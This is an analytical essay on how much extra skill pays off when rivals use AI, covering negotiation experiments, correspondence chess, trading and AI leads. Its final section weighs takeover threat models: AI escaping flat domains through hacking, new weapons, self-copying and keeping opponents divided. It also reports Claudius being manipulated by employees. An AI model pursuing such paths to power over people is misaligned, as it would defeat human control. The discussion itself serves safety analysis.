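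Real customers also found weaknesses that a simulation might miss. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had become the actual head of the business. When the Wall Street Journal's reporters tested the shop, it spent its money on a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Anthropic benefits from showing that its models can do useful work, so its account of these failures is more convincing than a success story would have been.

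The shop's results resemble KataGo's losses to programs trained to exploit its flaws. Claudius handled ordinary customers much better in the second phase, but someone trying to trick it could still succeed.

### Strong and weak bargainers

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents negotiated in four copies of the same market. In two copies, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

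In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these gains were 12 or 13 percent. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, although Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

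Some of Haiku's losses came from simple mistakes. It asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65.

The experiment used only two models, so it can't show whether the gains from greater bargaining skill would level off. But the possible gain in each deal is limited. If a seller will accept no less than $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $70, even a perfect negotiator can gain at most $30 over the worst possible deal.

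Small gains can still bring large rewards when a business repeats them. Suppose a shop buys goods for $70, sells them for $100, and has $25 of other expenses. If better bargaining cut the cost of the goods by 12 percent, the shop's profit would rise from $5 to $13.40.

In Project Deal, which model people had mattered more than how they told their agents to bargain. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found larger effects of instructions in a large contest between AI negotiators, which tested how well entrants could instruct an AI rather than comparing models as Project Deal did. In the contest, agents whose instructions emphasized warmth did well. Dominant instructions helped agents claim more value within the agreements they reached but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

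The employees in Project Deal hardly noticed which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The group is too small to rule out a real preference. If 65 percent of people would prefer Opus's results, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about 30 percent of the time.

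Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive one gets better deals. But people who can't tell they are getting worse deals have little reason to pay for a better agent.

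## What happens when rivals use the same AI

In Project Deal, the stronger agent helped buyers about as much as it helped sellers. If both sides of a sale switched from the weaker agent to the stronger one, and these effects simply added up, the price would rise by only 23 cents, so neither side would gain much at the other's expense.

A gain is *absolute* if someone does better than before and *relative* if they do better than their rivals. Rivals are at *parity* when their tools are about equally capable. At parity, nobody gets a relative gain, but everyone may still get an absolute one. If two hospitals adopt the same AI for diagnosis, more patients may recover at both, though neither hospital gains an advantage over the other. If two opposing election campaigns use the same AI, the effects may cancel out, so that neither campaign does better than before.

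### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. In the world championship final that began in June 2020, they had 50 days for every ten moves, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Every competitor could therefore play far better than any unaided human.

The table shows how often games in the finals ended in a draw. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The rest come from two reports by an ICCF official, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and the next year's report (Tani, 2026).

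| World championship finals | Years | Games that ended in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 1950–1984 | 37% |
| 11th to 20th | 1981–2011 | 52% |
| 21st to 30th | 2005–2019 | 78% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |
| 34th, about half finished by August 2026 | Since 2024 | 100% |

As late as the 15th correspondence chess final, which began in 1996, only 36 percent of games ended in a draw. The share passed half in the next final and 90 percent in the 29th, which began in 2015. Unaided players also draw more as they improve. In the 1886 world championship match, 25 percent of games were drawn, compared with more than 75 percent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches (The Spectator Australia, 2022). But correspondence players now draw even more often. In an open letter in *Correspondence Chess*, Nickel (2015), a correspondence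 grandmaster, described opponents "electronically armed to the teeth" whose playing strength had largely leveled out.

If two chess players both simply play the same engine's moves, the skill gap between them disappears. They also play well enough to avoid losing, so nearly every game is a draw. By contrast, if each player gained 1,000 Elo points, their expected scores against each other would not change.

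In the 33rd final, all 126 games that the players completed were draws. The only ten wins were awarded because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died suddenly, and the ten opponents who were still playing him shared the title. The other six players missed the title because they had already drawn with him. This is an extreme case of the paradox of skill, since the players had become so equal that only Dronov's death separated them.

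Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, thinks that people still contribute something. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply won, and says he came up with the long-term plans and used computers to check them. But he won on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. One player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four of the 120 games among the other sixteen players ended in a win. With so few wins, somebody would have come out slightly ahead even if all sixteen had been equally good. Edwards himself emphasizes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how hard it has become to win at the highest level.

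### Why engines start from unbalanced positions

Tournaments between engines have the same problem. TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, says that closely matched programs would draw nearly 90 percent of their slow games from balanced openings. If 95 games in a 100-game final were draws, the champion might win three games to two, which could easily be luck.

TCEC therefore makes the programs start from positions that favor one side. Each program plays both sides of every position, so the openings don't favor either program overall. A program that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one wins the pair of games 1.5 to 0.5.

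Engines normally rate White's advantage at the start of a game at 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. According to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025), most openings for the August 2025 TCEC final had ratings between 0.90 and 1.10, which puts them on the edge between a win and a draw. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that only 47 percent of games in the previous final ended in a draw.

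Sports leagues make teams more equal to keep results uncertain, whereas TCEC changes the starting position so that small differences in skill affect the result. Correspondence players have tried changing the scoring. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a test tournament that gives a player more credit for a draw if they have extra material on the board. Nickel wrote that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are drawn.

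A head start also becomes more secure as both sides become more skilled. The people who lost to Leela despite starting a rook ahead would almost always have won if they had used an equally strong engine. Outside chess, a shared AI might similarly protect the lead of whoever already has the most money, land or customers.

### Faster traders and the same profit

In financial markets, a tiny lead over equally sophisticated rivals can still bring a large reward. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines investments whose prices should move together, such as a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the futures price rises first, a fast trader can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

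The typical arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit in each did not shrink, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. Competition among faster traders closed the gap between the two prices sooner but didn't make it smaller, because its size depends on how far one price moves before the other adjusts.

An earlier version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* explains that exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first firm to react to news has an advantage even when everyone sees it at the same moment. A firm that is a millisecond late may get nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep spending on speed, although much of that spending only offsets what its rivals spend. The race also raises costs for other firms that offer to buy and sell, because faster traders can accept their offers before those firms update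 their prices.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second. Being one millisecond faster than a rival would then help only when news arrived just before a batch closed, with enough time for the faster trader to react but not the slower one. This would happen about 1 percent of the time, so traders would mostly have to compete by offering better prices. Small advantages in speed therefore bring large gains partly because of the exchange's rules.

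### Signals that fade

The fastest traders race again at each new price movement, but an advantage in analyzing news can disappear once other traders have the same tool. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models in academic research, describes work by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang in which ChatGPT predicted short-term share returns from news headlines without special financial training. Larger models were more useful, but Lopez-Lira and Tang also report that the strategy's returns declined as the use of language models spread.

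A trader whose model interprets a headline correctly earns little if other traders, using their own models, have already moved the price. Her model interprets headlines as accurately as before, but her profit may no longer cover her trading costs.

A decline in returns over time doesn't prove that rivals' models caused it. A model's training data may include what happened after old headlines, so the model can look too good on those and then seem to get worse on new ones. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites several papers about this leakage. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the problem by using headlines published after the model's training data ended, but other changes in the market could still have reduced the returns.

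### How long an AI lead lasts

The value of better AI depends partly on how quickly rivals can get something similar. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation gives another rough measure. The best score on it has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, Gemini 4 Carbon was about 1.2 months ahead of OpenAI's best model, 6.5 months ahead of Anthropic's and 7.2 months ahead of xAI's. A four-month lead would be worth about $3,300, or a fifth of Gemini's score. These figures apply only to this task, and another benchmark could rank the companies differently.

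The top model can change often even if no company is ahead. Suppose three equally good companies improve at the same steady rate, and each releases a model every six months, with the releases staggered two months apart. Every new model takes first place and loses it two months later, so each lead comes only from the timing of releases.

An AI developer can also have a lead that release dates don't show. The 722 mathematical manuscripts came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so its own researchers had a tool that nobody else could buy.

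A developer can also sell a restricted version of its model. A customer who uses GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards on is not on equal terms with OpenAI or anyone else with fuller access. Restricting the strongest cyber capabilities could help defenders if they get access first, because they could repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. But if open models catch up in four months, defenders would have only about four months to make those repairs.

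### People with AI against AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman make an argument similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They compare AI systems that pursue long-term plans with people who use AI for short-term tasks, meaning work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

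Barak and Edelman expect a firm run by an AI to have no great advantage over one run by a human with an AI adviser. The adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human could understand why. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. They think such plans are much less useful in business than in chess because the world is too unpredictable.

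They support this with Swedish army test scores, on a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, below the doctors' average of 7.4, but earned three times as much. Executives of larger companies did tend to score higher, since the average was 5.8 at the smallest companies in the data and 6.2 at medium-sized ones.

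The models improved steadily in Andon Labs' simulated year of business, which suggests that they can manage longer projects than Barak and Edelman's essay might lead one to expect. However, they didn't compete against people with AI advisers in the simulation.

Chess suggests that a human with AI may be able to hold out against an AI alone even where skill matters a great deal. Someone who copied the moves of an engine as strong as the opponent would draw nearly every slow game. Barak and Edelman's conclusion could therefore be right even in a field with steep returns to skill, but it fails if the human's tools are worse than the AI's. For example, a person who relied on the weakest program in Berg's chess data would have an expected score of only 3 percent against the strongest.

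Rivals with the same AI model may have very different amounts of computing power, and a company that can afford more attempts at a hard problem is more likely to solve it. Private data can also give one rival an advantage. For example, two retailers may use the same model to predict demand, but only one may have ten years of sales records.

Many people will also be slow to adopt new models. A government office that takes a year to approve each one is a year behind, and a year of progress was worth about $9,900 in the vending-machine simulation. Requiring a person to approve what the AI does can also slow it down. This hardly matters in correspondence chess, where players have about five days for each move, but no trader can approve an order within seven milliseconds. In the debate experiments, the AI lost its lead when it had to write at a human pace, and a campaign that had someone check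 every message might lose its lead too.

Some defenses don't require people to keep up with an attacker during the contest. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI tools to prove mathematically that important software is secure. If the proof covers every way of breaking in, even a much more capable attacker would find nothing in the software to exploit. As with proofs in Lean, someone must still check that the formal statement covers what matters. An attacker might also trick an employee instead.

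### When a short lead decides

The advantage from a four-month lead may disappear once the other side catches up, or it may last for years. Suppose two hostile countries each have 100 equally good drones, and Lanchester's square law describes a battle between them.

One country develops AI software that makes its drones 30 percent more effective, and its rival copies the software four months later. If they fight before then, the first country destroys the entire enemy fleet and has 48 drones left. Once the rival has the software, the two are evenly matched again.

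Now suppose that the AI speeds up the leader's drone factories instead. Both fleets had been growing by 5 percent a month, but the leader's now grows by 20 percent. By the time the rival copies the AI four months later, the leader has 207 drones and the rival has 122. Both fleets then grow by 20 percent a month, so the leader's remains 1.7 times as large even though the rival has the same AI. A year after the leader started using the AI, it has 892 drones against 523 and would win a battle with about 720 left.

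Even this lead would disappear if growth reached a limit. If a battery shortage limited each country to 1,000 drones, the leader would reach that number after about 13 months and the rival about three months later.

The lead also decides the battle only because, under the square law, a side's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. In a contest where strength rises slowly enough with resources, having 1.7 times the rival's resources would barely improve the leader's chances.

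An advantage that rivals will soon copy can still have lasting effects if its holder uses it to do something they can't undo. A spy who steals a secret design during a four-month lead still has it after the victim's defenses improve. A shop that uses the same lead to undercut a competitor may lose its new customers as soon as the competitor lowers its prices. A country that expects its lead to disappear therefore has a stronger reason to attack early than one whose lead will last.

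## Whether the ranking of domains predicts where superhuman AI would dominate

Greater skill wins most games of chess and proves more theorems, but it moves few votes in a well-fought election. This contrast suggests an argument that superhuman AI would not gain a decisive advantage over humanity. The argument has three premises:

1. Results among people rank domains by their return to skill.
2. The ranking stays the same above the human range.
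3. Nobody can gain a decisive advantage without winning in domains with flat returns, such as politics, business strategy and war.

If all of these are true, a machine could far surpass everyone at chess and mathematics and still not prevail over its rivals combined. The essays by Barak and Edelman and by Grace contain the best support for this argument, although neither states it in exactly this form.

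### Long plans and other resources

Barak and Edelman argue that anyone choosing a plan has to predict its effects, and that these predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Eventually the best forecaster does no better than someone who assumes things will go as they usually do. They therefore expect extra skill to help most with predictions a moderate distance into the future. They cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions on which nothing beats guessing.

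They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one run by a human with AI advisers. Both firms have AI engineers, so the AI chief executive can gain an advantage only through long-term strategy. They expect extra skill to add the least there. They think people would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals far outperformed people who used AI for short tasks.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI could easily learn long-term strategy by trial and error. If a plan has 50 steps and each has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 would reach the end and let the system learn whether the plan was good. Nobody can rerun a real merger the way a chess program can play millions of games or Andon Labs can restart its simulated year of business.

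They also cite the Swedish army's test scores as support. Members of parliament averaged 6.4, slightly below the chief executives of large companies. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a country or a company, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent. But the scores show who gets these jobs, not how much better a cleverer person would do them. Voters and boards also want charm, experience and loyalty, and few people who have all of these are also at the very top in intelligence.

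Barak and Edelman say only that their claims are more likely to be true than false. They admit they can't rule out an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition, whose decisions succeed for reasons it can't explain.

Grace argues that intelligence is only one of several resources that bring power. Others include money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and an AI system may have none of them. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is not enough to put them in charge. Even the most gifted people depend on other people's work. The project to build the first atomic bomb included John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of his time, and still took about 100,000 people several years.

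Grace also asks how much room each task leaves to improve on human performance. Solving a Rubik's cube leaves little, for example, while tasks that people do with clumsy methods leave plenty. A superhuman lawyer would beat human lawyers but might gain nothing against an equally good one. Grace guesses that the room for improvement is large overall and calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Her arguments count against treating a catastrophe as nearly certain, but they don't rule one out.

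### Why a domain can look flat among people

Presidential candidates and chief executives span a narrow range of skill, so even a steep return to skill would have little visible effect on their results (range restriction). The return may look steeper in chess than in politics partly because many beginners play chess but very few run a major party's presidential campaign.

Grace anticipates the objection that people are too similar to reveal what intelligence can do. She replies that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, according to guesses on a question-and-answer website. If those guesses are right, people differ a great deal even compared with the gap between random play and an amateur.

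This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all humans are nearly identical. But the argument about AI depends on the distance above human players, and this concerns the distance below them. It also comes from a game played by people of all skill levels, so it is weak evidence about the narrow group who compete for high office.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern takes nearly the opposite view of intelligence, arguing that people differ very little in absolute terms but that the differences still have large effects on who becomes rich or does important research. Intelligence hardly matters to any one day's decisions, but its benefits add up over a lifetime while much of the luck cancels out. Over 40 years, Grace's income gap would come to between $240,000 and $740,000. That is a lot of money for one person but far too little to control a country, so Grace and Gwern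 can both be right.

The claim that human results rank domains by their return to skill is therefore true only for the people in the data.

### A much stronger player in two similar domains

A ranking of domains that is perfectly accurate among people could still fail above the human range. Two invented domains illustrate this, both following Jerdee and Newman's formula, which separates luck from depth. In one, a coin toss decides 80 percent of contests and skill decides the rest (α = 0.8, β = 1). In the other, skill decides every contest, but the better player's chance of winning rises slowly with the skill gap (α = 0, β = 0.2). The table shows how often the better player wins, measuring skill in units of the gap between typical human rivals.

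| Lead over the opponent | Domain capped by luck | Shallow domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| 2 units | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| 5 units | 59.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 units | 60.0% | 88.1% |
| 20 units | 60.0% | 98.2% |

Among typical human rivals, the two domains are almost indistinguishable. An observer would need about 150,000 contests in each before the difference was twice its standard error. If the rivals were two units apart, about 3,800 would be enough, but there have been far fewer presidential elections than that, and nobody has measured the candidates' skill. A sensible observer would therefore rank the two domains equally. But a player 20 units ahead would almost always win in the shallow domain and still lose four times in ten in the other domain.

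The difference grows if a plan requires several victories in a row. The player who is 20 units ahead would win five consecutive contests 91 percent of the time in the shallow domain, but only 8 percent of the time in the domain capped by luck. But if the plan needed only a majority of 101 independent contests, the same player would succeed about 98 percent of the time in the domain capped by luck, so a plan's requirements can matter as much as the domain's return to skill.

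*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives a general reason to expect that much stronger players are possible. The human brain evolved to make bows and arrows and to outwit other people, not to write programs or play chess, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be surprising if such a brain were close to the best possible design for thinking.

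That is convincing as an argument about thinking, but it doesn't show which domains reward better thinking. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes the dangers of AI seriously, accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns where there is a lot of noise. It also doubts that any agent could work out a strange series of small actions that would reliably start a civil war in Brazil.

Watching a much better player compete is the surest way to tell whether luck limits what skill can achieve in a domain or the domain simply has little skill to master. The persuasion experiments included this test and showed that the best human persuaders were not at the limit. The forecasting contests can't yet settle the question, because AI is not clearly ahead of the best human teams.

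### Ways around a flat domain

An agent that wants power can often choose which contests to enter. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples of people who avoided a hard problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow markings on the floor. The US National Security Agency doesn't have to break an encryption algorithm if it can tap cables, steal keys or intercept computers in the mail. An AI that could not outguess enemy generals might instead help build weapons that made the generals' skill less important.

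*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, possibly including new weapons of mass destruction. If one side got such weapons well before its rivals, it could win a war even if both sides had equally good strategists.

In Yudkowsky's scenario for gaining power through technology, an AI learns to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machines that give it a great advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that if thinking alone could solve the problem of protein shapes, such machines would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI system, has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but the machines have not followed. AlphaFold only predicts shapes, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could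 also do the later steps. Still, solving one hard intellectual problem did not remove the practical obstacles to building the machines.

An AI that was no better than anyone else at picking shares could still get money by breaking into computer networks, which may be easier. Nintil reports that a meatpacking company paid $11 million in 2021 to end an attack on its computers.

A small edge can also grow when an agent uses it repeatedly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with the best chess program of 2016, which was rated 476 points higher. The program's expected score was 94 percent in a single game, and its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8 percent if no game were drawn. Gains in different parts of a process can multiply. If a research project's output is the product of ten factors, improving each by 10 percent multiplies the output by about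 2.6.

Software has a further advantage because its owner can copy a Go program in a moment, whereas a world-class human player takes at least 15 years to train. Yudkowsky's example of what people lose by being unable to copy skill is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 members of the public in 62 moves. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, but the team could not give every voter the skill of its best player. Yudkowsky admits that the example is weaker than it first seemed, because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions.

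Thousands of copies of an AI are less valuable than thousands of independent experts, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. An opponent who finds a flaw in one copy can also use it against the others, as opponents of the Go program KataGo could.

The Nintil essay argues that speed, memory and planning could be enough to make AI dangerous, even without unknown technology or superhuman persuasion. Its example is a company like Google whose employees could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times as fast as other people. Given enough time, it says, such a company could threaten humanity. Much of the company's advantage would come from avoiding meetings and misunderstandings, not from predicting further ahead.

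A planner can also prefer plans that don't depend on long-range predictions. Nintil points out that no amount of persuasion could have made Germans in the 1930s care only about making paper clips. Hitler gained support partly by appealing to an existing sense of national humiliation. An AI seeking influence could likewise look for a cause that is already popular instead of trying to create one.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI would need to find only one strategy that gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That standard is too strict, because every ambitious company also needs only one such strategy, and none has taken over the world.

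Yudkowsky makes the related argument that we may be as unable to list what a superhuman AI could invent as people in the eleventh century were to list the technologies of the twenty-first. He acknowledges that no evidence could defeat this argument, so it would sound equally good in a world with nothing left to discover. He also says it doesn't justify certainty that an AI slightly smarter than humans would take over.

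Given these possibilities, a decisive advantage probably doesn't always require winning in flat domains. But an AI might still be unable to gain one, because each way of avoiding those domains has its own obstacles.

### What would slow such an agent down

Researchers often have to wait for physical processes. Suppose a team spends 60 percent of its time thinking and 40 percent waiting for experiments. If it could think 100 times as fast, the project would go only about two and a half times as fast, and even instant thought would make it barely faster than that.

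Yudkowsky notes that astronomers already compete for telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. But he also points out that many laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time, rather than equipment, usually limits the work. He adds that a fast thinker could learn more from existing data and would have a strong reason to build faster instruments. Building those instruments would also take time, so the delay might shrink but not disappear.

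An AI's power also depends on where it is. Nintil says that an AI in a data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. Today's networks give an AI far more opportunities. But a very large model can run well only on powerful computers, and a few companies own most of them. Nintil concludes that good security at those companies could greatly limit an AI's ability to copy itself. The essay's reviewers were less confident about the companies' security and about how much computing power future models would need.

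Grace emphasizes that people can refuse to give AI systems legal and economic power. They might not let AI systems own property, vote or receive wages, in which case the profits from the systems' work would go to their owners. Employers might also choose a less able person whose motives they understand over an AI whose motives they can't check. Such preferences may not last if the AI is much better and competitors are willing to use it. And an AI owned by a government or a large company could use its owner's money and legal rights.

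Organized opposition is a stronger obstacle, but it requires people to notice the danger and work together. Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which can do far more than any individual and pursue goals that differ from the public's. Corporations cause serious problems, but other organizations have so far kept them more or less under control. The Aztecs' enemies, by contrast, joined Cortés instead of uniting against him. A more capable AI might be better at keeping its opponents divided, but they might have AI of their own.

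The total amount of AI work matters too. Grace thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much of the work serves the systems' own goals and how quickly people respond.

### Better predictors than a single scale

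A single scale from luck to skill combines several features that can change independently. The table gives rough ratings of four activities on six of these features.

| | Proving theorems | Trading shares | Winning a presidential election | Breaking into computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Headroom above the best humans | Large | Probably small at the best funds | Unknown | Probably large |
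| Repetition | Almost unlimited | Thousands of bets a day | One contest every few years | Many possible targets |
| Checking an attempt | Quick and reliable | Slow for long-term bets | Only on election day | Usually quick |
| Opposition | None | Rivals copy good strategies | A rival of similar strength | Defenders repair flaws |
| Resources needed besides skill | Computing power | Capital | Money, allies and the right to hold office | Computing power and access |

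More skill could make a trader very rich but barely change a presidential candidate's prospects, because only the trader can use a small edge thousands of times. A single scale from luck to skill would not show this difference, since trading and elections would both be near the luck end.

Proving theorems and breaking into networks would both be near the skill end of the ranking. An AI can practice either and quickly learn whether an attempt worked. But a theorem by itself brings little power, whereas an intruder may gain money, secrets or control of other computers and use them in the next attack. Superhuman skill at breaking into networks is therefore more likely to lead to power, unless defenders get equally good tools first.

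The table also shows which changes would make a flat domain steeper. Better simulations would let an AI practice a long plan many times before trying it, although it would learn the wrong lessons from an inaccurate one. A political party could use AI in thousands of local elections, where a small edge would win some close races even if it rarely decided the presidency.
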